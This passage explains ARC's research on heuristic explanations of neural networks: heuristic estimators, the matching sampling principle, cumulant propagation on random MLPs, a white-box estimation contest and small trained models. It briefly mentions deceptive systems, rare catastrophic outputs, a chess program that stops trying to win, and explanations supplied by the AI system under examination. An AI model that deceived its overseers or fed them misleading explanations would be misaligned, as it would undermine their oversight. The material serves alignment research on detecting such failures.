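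An explanation might also predict the activation r exactly for every photograph without anyone realising that r registers indoor scenes. An overseer would need a bridging hypothesis to connect r to indoor scenes. Causal scrubbing tests such connections, but it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, as Alice's smile and her mood might in Christiano's simulated room.

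## Can an explanation be defined by the questions it lets an algorithm answer?

ARC's definition requires the explanation of a network to be complete before anyone chooses the questions. The explanation must then let an algorithm, called the estimator, quickly give good answers to numerical questions about the network, such as how often it outputs "dog".

### Estimates from arguments

In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described such an algorithm, which they called a heuristic estimator, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and an argument π, and returns an estimate of X, written G(X | π). Like a program that checks mathematical proofs, it doesn't search for arguments and only works out what follows from those it receives. The paper left open whether an efficient heuristic estimator exists.

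Under the presumption of independence, the estimator treats two quantities as independent when π contains no connection between them. ARC gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, so the presumption gives an average output of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because only three bits have to be 1 and the calculation counted x₂ twice. An argument that included the shared bit would correct the estimate.

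The quantity doesn't have to be random. Suppose X is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so G should return 90. If π shows that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5. If π also shows that the digit for √102 is 4, the estimate should go back to 90. The estimate represents what it is reasonable to believe after only part of the calculation, even though anyone with a calculator could find X exactly.

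It is harder to define "reasonable". The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and if π proves that X lies between two limits, the estimate should lie there too. But an estimator can satisfy both conditions and still give silly answers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was too low by 2, it should already have added 2. In the simplest form:

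G(X − G(X | π) | π) = 0

The inner G gives the estimate, X minus that estimate is the error, and the outer G estimates the error from the same argument.

The problem with this formula is that it tests G on questions about G's own output. A program could satisfy it by recognising questions of this form and returning 0, without improving its other estimates. The formula also gives little guidance on what G should return for a simple sum or circuit, because even its simplest cases contain the code of G.

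Christiano and colleagues then tried replacing the outer G with an average over many problems. The errors would have to be uncorrelated with certain predictors, which are quantities calculated from each problem. Suppose each problem asks for 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers that average zero. An estimator that always answers 3b is right on average, but its error is 2a, which anyone who knows a can predict.

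This condition may require too much computation for harder problems. The standard way to combine several partial estimates is linear regression, which finds the best weight for each. The researchers proved that finding these weights can be at least as hard as 3SAT, a well-known problem with no known efficient method. Regression can also give absurd results, such as a negative estimate for a sum of products of positive numbers. The researchers left open what form the principle should take.

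In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a critic of this work still endorses some earlier objections but now grants that ARC has identified an interesting class of questions combining logic and statistics. ARC's more practical problem was that it had no benchmark for deciding when an estimator was good enough. In 2025 it chose random sampling as the benchmark.

### How structure can beat sampling

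ARC imagines a program that checks a network's outputs and returns 1 for any that are catastrophic. Suppose someone studies the program and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who didn't know the conditions would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect one catastrophic output, but anyone who knew them could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million samples, or three million in all.

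These figures are bare minimums, because a million samples contain on average only one input that meets a given condition, and often none. An estimate accurate to within 10% or 20% would take about a hundred times as many samples with either method, so the ratio between the methods would stay the same.

The calculation depends on the conditions being independent. If the same inputs met all three, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. We can't tell from the three separate probabilities whether the conditions are independent, so the explanation has to include that information. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated.

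### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) compares an estimator with random sampling for the same computing time. A number ε sets the precision. Sampling with 1/ε² random inputs takes 1/ε² runs of the network, and its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For example, ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs. In the first version of the principle, ARC claims that:

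- for every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that
- for every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that
- for every ε, G runs in at most a constant multiple of the time sampling takes, is mechanistic, and satisfies

(G(θ, π, ε) − 𝔼[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]

The estimator G is fixed before the weights, so it can't contain information about a particular network. Anything it needs besides the weights has to be in the explanation π. A copy of the weights would be useless as an explanation, because G already has them. Since π is fixed before ε, it has to support both rough and precise estimates.

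The inputs are strings of random bits, but we can still ask about other kinds of input, such as photographs of animals. We can take a network that turns random bits into such photographs, connect it to the classifier, and treat the two as one network.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to train π alongside the network using a similar amount of compute. It also argues that a network with much more independent structure than it has weights would be an "outrageous coincidence". ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes a related conjecture about the length of explanations for certain circuits.

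This version of the principle has a loophole because π can contain the answer. For the small network from the beginning, which outputs 1 when its first two bits are both 1, the explanation could be "1/4". The estimator would return that number quickly and without error, but π would be no help with any other question.

To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator must now estimate the average output over x for a given c, using an explanation that doesn't depend on c. It has to do as well as sampling on average over random contexts:

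𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼ₓ[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_c[Varₓ[M_θ(c, x)]]

Suppose c and x each have 100 bits, and the network outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and at least one of c₁ and c₂ is 1. Its average output over x is 1/4 for three quarters of the contexts c and 0 for the rest. A list of these averages would need about 10³⁰ entries, far more than π can hold, but a one-line description of how the four bits determine the output is enough to work out the average in any context.

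Each context therefore acts as a question about the network, and π has to help with questions its author couldn't foresee. We can also decide what c controls. In the dog classifier, c could fix part of the photograph. If we add a small program that reports a chosen activation, c could also select which activation it reports. An explanation that left out r, the activation that registers indoor scenes, would then lead to poor answers whenever c selected r. ARC's principle applies to the classifier with or without the added program, but an explanation that is good enough without the program may not be good enough with it.

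This repair works only if there are many more contexts than π has room to list. If c had just ten bits and the network were reasonably large, π could still contain all 1,024 answers.

The repair also requires good answers only on average. ARC can't require them in every context, because c might be the code for an arbitrary program that the network runs on x, and π can't explain a program that hasn't been chosen yet. An estimator may therefore be badly wrong in rare contexts. Suppose the average variance is 0.25, and the estimate is off by 1 in one context in a million and exact in the others. The average squared error is then 0.000001, which satisfies the bound if the estimator has time for at most 250,000 runs. With more time, it would have to reduce the error.

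### What counts as mechanistic

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be almost trivial, because random sampling meets its limits on time and expected error without needing an explanation. The principle's connection to understanding therefore depends on "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't defined but illustrates with examples.

Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n input bits has an average output of 0, but reveals nothing else about its structure. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for 100-bit inputs. The runs show that 100 of the 2ⁿ outputs are 1, but they give no structural reason to change the estimate for the others.

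This seems perverse, because anyone who saw 100 ones in a row would suspect that the network always outputs 1. ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 once π contains that explanation. Until then, the estimator's enormous error shows that π is incomplete, which sampling would not reveal because it would give the right answer.

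In 2026, ARC gave another example. Let λ(i) be 1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that λ is 1 for 520 and −1 for 480, so the values add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000, which gives 0.04. The mechanistic method presumes that λ is 1 half the time and that its values are unrelated, so it counts each unchecked value as 0. It divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004.

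In 2025 ARC had suggested the absence of random sampling as a rough test of whether a method is mechanistic, while admitting that the test wasn't entirely correct. The later example shows why, since the 1,000 numbers could have been drawn at random in both cases. A mechanistic estimator may use randomness to decide what to check, but it may not assume that what it hasn't checked resembles what it has. Its presumptions can still be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero, but not that its values are unrelated in the required sense. ARC claims that if they are related, somebody could supply an argument that corrects the estimate.

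ARC applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two activations rise and fall together on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume they do so in general. By this standard, the calculation with three independent conditions is only partly mechanistic, because it uses samples to estimate the probability of each condition.

ARC counts mean propagation and covariance propagation as mechanistic. Mean propagation calculates the average of each activation from the averages in the previous layer. Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of activations vary together, by approximating each layer's activations with a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. An explanation π can improve these methods, for example by listing the pairs that matter when there isn't time to track them all.

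We could avoid the undefined word by requiring an estimator to do better than random sampling, which anyone can check. But choosing the samples more cleverly can also do better. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, spreading the samples more evenly over the inputs reduced the error by a factor of up to about ten. A modest advantage over random sampling is therefore weak evidence of understanding, although an advantage as large as the one in the example with three conditions would be hard to get without it.

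### A circuit that ignores ninety of its inputs

An estimator must also handle facts that have no interesting explanation. The earlier circuit has an average output of 0.49, where a rough calculation suggests 0.5. The difference might have a structural reason, such as several gates sharing an input, and π should then include it. But ARC also considers a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. If that circuit happens to output 1 for 502 of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits, its average is also 0.49. Coin tosses would give about 512 ones, give or take 16, so there is nothing to explain about 502.

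In this case π should include the fact that only ten bits matter, because that is part of the circuit's structure. It should not include the count of 502, because ARC regards the count as part of the circuit's unexplainable randomness. The estimator has to find the count itself by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of the ten bits. If it doesn't have time to run them all, it should check as many as it can and count each of the others as 1/2.

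Here are the typical errors of the two methods, if the 1,024 outputs behave like fair coin tosses:

| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Estimator that knows only ten bits matter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

The estimator's relative advantage is smallest with 512 runs, when its squared error is a quarter of sampling's. ARC expects that even the best mechanistic estimate will often be only slightly better than sampling at some budgets, because most of the remaining work is checking cases one by one. It therefore claims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

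An estimator can also match sampling even when π omits some of the structure. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a set of models with fewer than 1,500 weights, therefore also uses surprise accounting. This measure, described earlier and expressed in bits, provides a notion of "full understanding".

### Finding the explanation during training

The principle as stated so far is only that a good π exists, which is little use if nobody can find it. In another ARC version, called "train and explain", the claim is that for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. Both start from the same random seed, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step. T produces the trained weights and E produces π. The estimator must then do as well as sampling on average over both seeds and contexts.

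E can follow every step of training and add to π as T adds structure to the weights. If E takes as long as T, producing the explanation doubles the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst possible weights and E can choose the most helpful explanation.

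A network might be much harder to explain once it is finished than if someone had watched it train. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten to hide which of several equivalent algorithms the programmer started from. ARC thinks that if a network's weights hid its algorithm this well, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. An algorithm that followed the training could instead record each piece of structure as it appeared. Christiano drew a similar conclusion about the lookup table that copies a deceptive system.

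*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* attaches a similar condition to the broader conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any other kind. The estimator must have access to the training process or to whatever other process selected the weights. The intuition behind the conjecture is that checking things blindly should never work better than choosing carefully what to check. The paper calls the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies.

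### One estimator for every program

The architecture M can also be a universal Turing machine that runs θ as a program on c and x. ARC stops every program after a million steps so that running time isn't an issue. If the principle is true, one estimator could handle all such programs, given an explanation of each at most a constant factor longer than the program.

An estimator that could do this would establish the principle for every architecture. We can turn any network into a program by combining its weights with a fixed amount of code that describes its architecture, so we could give this program to the universal estimator instead of building a separate estimator for each architecture.

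ARC also considers a version without explanations, in which c is the program. The estimator only has to do well on average over random programs, most of which have no interesting structure. But every program has some chance of appearing, so as ε shrinks, the estimates have to approach the right answer for every program, however intricate. Without π, the estimator would probably have to search for structure systematically.

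Compression might help extend the approach from random programs to structured ones. If a program has structure that would mislead the estimator, we may be able to write a much shorter program that quickly reconstructs the original. This shorter program could serve as π, and an estimator that works for all incompressible programs could be applied to it. ARC has not shown that such a compression always exists, and it is unsure whether E could find one during training. In 2026, ARC wrote that some form of compression was still its best guess for the right way to describe structure, but that it didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

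### Does the estimator have to check the explanation?

An explanation might contain false claims about the network. ARC doesn't think the estimator needs to be able to detect them, at least in "train and explain". If the principle holds for a given training algorithm, the estimates are accurate on average over training runs, whether or not G can check what E wrote.

Requiring G to check everything would also exclude some useful explanations. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E has followed the search, so it can report this in π, but it has no short proof. The estimator has to accept the report without checking it.

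This refines the rule ARC applied to the circuit with ten relevant bits. An explanation should leave out chance facts that nobody selected for, such as the count of 502. But if the training process searched for an unusual result, π should include that.

If ARC gave the estimator G more time, by a factor of the length of θ, it could require explanations that G can check. The extra time would compensate for the extreme averages one could find by searching through every setting of the weights. For a network with a billion weights, G would be at least a billion times slower, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

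Anyone who relies on an unchecked explanation therefore has to trust the process that produced it. That could be reasonable for developers who run E on their own training process. It would be much riskier if π came from another company or from the AI system they were examining.

### One explanation for all questions

ARC can nearly state its principle without ε. Running a network on m separate inputs and averaging the outputs can be treated as running one larger network. The larger network's output has 1/m of the variance of the original's and takes m times as long to compute. Matching one sample from the larger network is therefore equivalent to matching m samples from the original.

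In 2026 Christiano proposed a version based directly on the computing budget m, with an estimator G_m for each budget. G_m should estimate a randomly generated quantity X, such as the average output of a network with random weights, well without any explanation. ARC calls this claim for random networks the average-case version of the principle. For a trained network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes that a single explanation π with roughly a trillion parameters would make G_m(X | π) equally good at answering random questions about that network.

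ARC had previously imagined explaining specific phenomena, which meant deciding which ones were worth explaining. In the new version, π must explain the network itself, which brings it closer to a universal explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC wants to capture all of a model's learned structure. A model's behaviour also contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail, such as the count of 502, and the estimator should capture more of it as m grows.

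A critic could still search for a question that π handles badly. If a question takes n bits to specify, the critic has 2ⁿ questions to choose from. Christiano says that the estimator may need another n bits of advice to answer the chosen question. There are about a million 20-bit questions, and each could come with its own 20 bits of advice. But 20 bits are enough to write down a probability to about six decimal places, so the advice could contain the answer. The evidence that π explains the network therefore has to come from typical questions, which the estimator can answer without extra advice.

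A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it should make it possible to predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. This would also require explaining the opponent. The explanation should also help find positions where the program plays badly because the assumptions its play depends on don't hold.

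If the program stopped trying to win in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning from those positions would fall, because π has to include the mechanisms by which trying makes a win more likely. But the estimator would never output the statement that the program "is not trying to win". Similarly, it could give the rules of chess only in answer to a precise question about them, and could not explain them to a person.

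### How does this compare with epistemic dominance?

Christiano's 2019 definition and ARC's principle both require somebody or something to do at least as well as a given computation, but they apply this requirement to different things:

| | Epistemic dominance | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has to do well | An overseer, A[C] | An estimator with an explanation π |
| What it is compared with | Every set of beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to C | Random sampling of the network's outputs |
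| Questions | Every bounded quantity, including facts about the world | Average outputs in random contexts |
| Standard | A judge defers to the overseer after learning any "nice" fact about both sets of beliefs | The squared error is at most that of sampling, on average |
| Limit on resources | Ideally only slightly more than C has | About the length of the weights for π, and the time of sampling for G |
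| Main informal term | "Reasonable" | "Mechanistic" |

The dominance condition is closely related to the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. We can rewrite the condition as 𝔼[X − 𝔼₁[X] | Φ] = 0, which means the judge can't predict the overseer's error from any nice fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The judge takes the place of the outer G in the 2024 formula. An overseer therefore can't pass by giving special answers to questions about its own errors, but the result depends on what the judge knows.

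Dominance does not imply the matching sampling principle. Suppose C runs a network on 10,000 random inputs and prints the average. It is reasonable to ascribe this estimate to C, so a judge must expect an overseer that dominates C to be at least as accurate. If the overseer needs only slightly more time than C, then from the judge's standpoint it meets ARC's limits on time and average error. But it could meet them by sampling the network itself. Dominance doesn't restrict how an overseer arrives at its beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee a mechanistic estimate.

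Matching sampling doesn't imply dominance either. With 512 runs of the circuit that ignores 90 inputs, the mechanistic estimator is more accurate than random sampling. But 512 random samples would include about 200 of the combinations that the estimator hasn't checked. A judge who learned the sampled average would therefore adjust the estimator's answer, which dominance doesn't allow. The overseer with only the more reliable of two signals failed for the same reason, although it was more accurate than the computation it was judging.

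The two standards also allow different questions, because ARC's principle covers only quantities that a program defines. To get from good estimates to dominance, we would need to show, among other things, that every belief one could reasonably ascribe to a network affects the answer to some question that c can express. This is easy for the activation r, because c can select it directly. For the simulated Alice's mood, someone would first have to write a program that recognises her mood from the positions of atoms, and that program would have to contain the bridging hypothesis that Christiano wanted the overseer to find.

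## How much of this has been achieved on actual networks?

ARC's estimators can beat random sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights. ARC also has partial results on one narrow kind of trained network, but it cannot yet fully explain even very small trained networks.

### Random half-spaces

ARC began with a problem that barely involves a network. Given k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space, the problem is to find the probability that another random direction x lies within 90 degrees of all of them. The points within 90 degrees of a given direction form a half-space, so this probability is the fraction of the space that all k half-spaces share. The same calculation gives the probability that a one-layer network with the activation function max(0, z), known as ReLU, outputs only zeros.

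Each half-space contains x half the time, so presuming independence gives 1/2^k. That is the right average over random choices of directions, but the half-spaces for any particular choice overlap a little more or less. The estimator has to use the directions to calculate the difference.

ARC does this one half-space at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if x is in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The product h₁h₂…h_k is 1 only when x is in all of them, so the average of the product is the probability we want. The product is too complicated to average directly, so the estimator approximates it with a polynomial, starting with the constant 1. At each step it multiplies the polynomial by the next h_t and finds the polynomial of degree at most d that fits the result with the smallest average squared error. The estimate is the exact average of the final polynomial.

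For example, if two directions in a plane are 60 degrees apart, their half-planes share a wedge of 120 degrees, so the true probability is 1/3, while independence would give 1/4. If d = 1, the best approximation to h₁ is 1/2 + (2/π)(v₁·x), where v₁·x is the cosine of the angle between v₁ and x. Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + (2/π²) cos 60°, or about 0.351. With terms up to degree 3, the estimate is 0.329.

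To match sampling with N samples, ARC needs a polynomial whose degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most N, where n is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the polynomial is a quadratic with about 5,000 coefficients. Fitting them by ordinary regression takes time proportional to N², which is too slow. ARC made the time roughly proportional to N by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when the variables are normally distributed.

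ARC has extended the method to other averages of products of random factors, provided the factors are symmetric enough. One is the chance that random true-or-false values satisfy a random list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. Another is the permanent of a matrix of random 1s and −1s, which is calculated like the determinant but with every term added. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are unevenly distributed or chosen by a learning algorithm.

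The explanation π is empty in all these problems. ARC treats the random directions as the context c, which leaves no trained weights for π to explain. The same holds for networks with random weights, so both kinds of problem test only the estimator G. They can't show whether a trained network has a good explanation, or whether anyone could find one.

### Correlations among three or more activations

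*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies a related method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layered networks described at the beginning. Each network has n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n activations. The researchers draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and each input independently from a standard normal distribution. With n = 256 and L = 4, a network has about 330,000 weights.

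The estimator receives the weights of a particular network and must estimate the average of each output. Averaging over all possible weights as well wouldn't help with any one network, though it would be easy, because positive and negative weights are equally likely and the answer is zero.

The method, cumulant propagation, extends the covariance propagation described earlier from pairs of activations to larger groups. The first cumulant of a variable, κ(X), is its average. The second cumulants are the covariance κ(X, Y) and the variance κ(X, X). The third is whatever remains of the average of XYZ after we account for the single variables and the pairs:

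𝔼[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

Suppose X and Y are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Z is their product. Every pair of these variables is uncorrelated, but the third cumulant is 1, because XYZ always equals 1. Suppose a network computes max(0, X + Y + Z − 2). The output is 1 when all three variables are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1/4. If Z were independent of X and Y, the average would be 1/8. An estimator that tracks only averages and pairwise correlations would give the same estimate in both cases.

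### From one layer to the next

A layer of the network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies ReLU to each sum. The cumulants of the sums can be computed exactly from the cumulants of the activations. For instance, the variance of 2X + 3Y is 4κ(X, X) + 12κ(X, Y) + 9κ(Y, Y), and similar formulas give the higher cumulants. Applying ReLU requires an approximation. The estimator replaces ReLU with a polynomial chosen to fit best if the sum is normally distributed with its estimated average and variance. A formula then gives the cumulants of the polynomial's output from those of its input.

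A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), let u = h₁ − h₂, and let the output be max(0, u). h₁ and h₂ each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is 0.180. The average of u is 0. Its variance is 0.682 if we ignore the covariance and 0.322 if we include it. If u were normal, the average output would be 0.399 times the square root of the variance.

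| What we track | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 0.329 |
| Also the covariance of h₁ and h₂ | 0.227 |
| Also the fourth cumulant of u | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

(The third cumulant of u is zero, because u is as likely to be positive as negative.) Each addition helps, but the estimate is still poor because u is far from normal. u is exactly 0 whenever h₁ and h₂ are both 0, which happens about 35% of the time. In a wide random network, each sum has hundreds of small contributions, so it is nearly normal and its higher cumulants are small.

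The estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K. A set of 256 activations has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, so each higher order takes much more storage and computing time. For third and higher orders, the researchers found a compressed form, which they call the factorised version, that reduces both by a factor of about n without changing the estimates.

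They also needed a separate treatment for cumulants that include the same activation more than once. The covariance of two different activations is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers are small enough for the estimator to drop. An activation's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping its higher powers leaves an error that remains in wide networks. When they removed their corrections for this, the estimates stopped improving with width and no longer matched sampling on wide networks.

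### What ARC has proved and measured

Two results have been proved for networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width n grows. To reach an expected squared error of ε², random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation takes no longer than this, up to a constant factor. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

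The proofs require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The researchers believe they could extend the proofs to ReLU with more work. The constant factors also depend on the number of layers, so the theorems don't give the width at which the method outperforms the alternative for a network of a given depth.

They measured this on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To get the correct answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorised version beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

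In theory, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width, and measurements on four-layer networks agreed once the networks were wide enough. The researchers conjecture that the error also grows with the number of layers, L, and is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Doubling the number of layers could then multiply the error by 16 when K = 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

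Counting arithmetic operations also makes the current program look faster than it is. Most of the operations are matrix multiplications, which computers do quickly, but a small number of other operations take up most of the running time. The researchers expect that better programming could fix this.

### Rare outputs

The method has its largest advantage on rare events, which sampling handles worst. If an event has probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N). Once p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p, so guessing zero without running the network would be more accurate.

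To create rare events, the researchers took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They compared an estimator using K = 3 with about 5,700 random samples, which took a similar number of operations. For events with a probability of around two in a million, about a hundred times too rare to expect even one in that many samples, the estimator's typical error was less than 30% of the probability. It remained better than all the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

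ARC cares about this kind of question because a catastrophic output should be rare. But the event here is a single, almost normally distributed number crossing a threshold in a random network. In a trained network, a failure could depend on a mechanism that almost never operates, and the general shape of the distribution would then be little help in predicting it.

### Deep, narrow and repeated weights

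Even for random networks, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the answer must be ever more precise. Both questions are also open for weights that are not normally distributed or not independent of one another.

ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder than random MLPs. Each layer of a random MLP has fresh weights, so an accidental pattern in one layer is unlikely to fit the next, whereas a pattern in a recurrent network can keep building from step to step. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation a computer can, so ARC thinks an estimator for random ones might be major progress towards the matching sampling principle in general.

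### An open contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve its methods in a contest with more than $150,000 in prizes, run with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows" but expresses strong confidence that someone can improve them.

Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average of each activation within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The score depends on the squared error in the last layer, and lower scores are better. A program that uses fewer operations than allowed has its score reduced by up to half. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithm would not use sampling.

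According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first full round used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, four times as deep as those in the warm-up. The budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 inputs.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first round "tended to be based on variations of sampling", though AIcrowd had not yet finished re-evaluating those entries on new networks at the time. For the second round, which has a deadline of 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

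The conjectured error formula suggests how much this might help. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 in the first round to 1/64 in the second, the same as in the four-layer networks of width 256 where ARC's method beat sampling. The budget is again enough for about 65,000 runs. However, the researchers found the effect of depth hard to analyse precisely, and the organisers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

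The first round doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, because the conjecture is about the best possible mechanistic method, not the best one contestants could find in six weeks. But the round shows that ARC's advantage over sampling depends on the shape of the network, even when the weights are random and there is nothing for π to explain.

A good score wouldn't prove that a method is mechanistic, so ARC offers a separate, discretionary prize for the best algorithmic idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favor new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code. Clever sampling can still qualify if it relies on an interesting observation about the network's structure.

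### Training with an estimator

Cumulant propagation produces estimates that change smoothly with the weights, so developers can use it to train a network by estimating the average error, working out how each weight affects it, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports that Fischer and colleagues (2022) used similar methods to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Their work focused on averages and covariances.

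ARC's researchers tried the method by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The training worked, but was slightly less efficient than standard training, which uses random samples. They suggest the estimates may get worse as training proceeds, since the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, the output doubled because of a relationship among all three variables. Random weights rarely make the output depend much on such a relationship, but training can if that reduces the error. It is therefore reasonable to assume that high-order cumulants are small in an untrained network, but risky to assume so in a trained one.

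The researchers have proposed, but not yet carried out, a method that divides a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. The estimator would use an explanation for the structured part and something like cumulant propagation for the random part. It would probably need a record of the training to find the structured part.

### A trained second layer

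ARC's most developed theoretical work on trained networks is about MLPs with one very wide hidden layer. The weights from the inputs to the hidden layer are random and fixed, and only the weights v from the hidden layer to the single output are trained. ARC wants an estimator that, for any v, matches sampling on average over the random weights.

This is the first case that needs π. Let f(x) be the network's output before its last activation function. We can approximate f closely with a polynomial in the inputs, and π lists the polynomial's coefficients. The coefficients of degree d form a table with d dimensions, which ARC labels with the Hebrew letter shin, ש.

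The hidden layer must be wide enough for π to hold these tables. With ten inputs and a million hidden activations, v has a million entries, so π may also contain about a million numbers. The table for degree six alone has 10⁶ entries. ARC says π has room for every table the estimator needs as long as the hidden layer has more activations than the number of samples that sampling would use. It also believes an algorithm could learn the tables while the network trains, as "train and explain" requires.

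The estimator must then compute the average output from the coefficients. It uses the cumulants of f, each of which is an infinite sum of products of the tables. For example, suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The average of f is 0 and its variance is 3. Its third cumulant is 6, which comes entirely from multiplying all three terms together, since x₁ · x₂ · x₁x₂ = x₁²x₂² is never negative. A realistic f has many more terms, and the number of products grows rapidly.

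If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. For layers that are large but not that wide, ARC had made what it called substantial partial progress by 2025, but had no complete solution. It was looking for ways to identify and skip products too small to matter.

This would be a real test of the matching sampling principle, because v could be chosen to make the estimator fail. But the network is far simpler than the ones people use. Its hidden layer is never trained, so it can't develop new features such as the curve detector in the dog classifier. ARC was also unsure whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

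### Very small trained models

AlgZoo is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 weights each, in which every layer is trained. The models do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC's standard for understanding them is still demanding. If a model gives the right answer 95% of the time, a mechanistic estimator has to estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, in roughly the time it takes to run the model on 10,000 random inputs. Knowing roughly which algorithm the model uses isn't enough, because that may not show how often the model is wrong. The explanation must also do well under surprise accounting.

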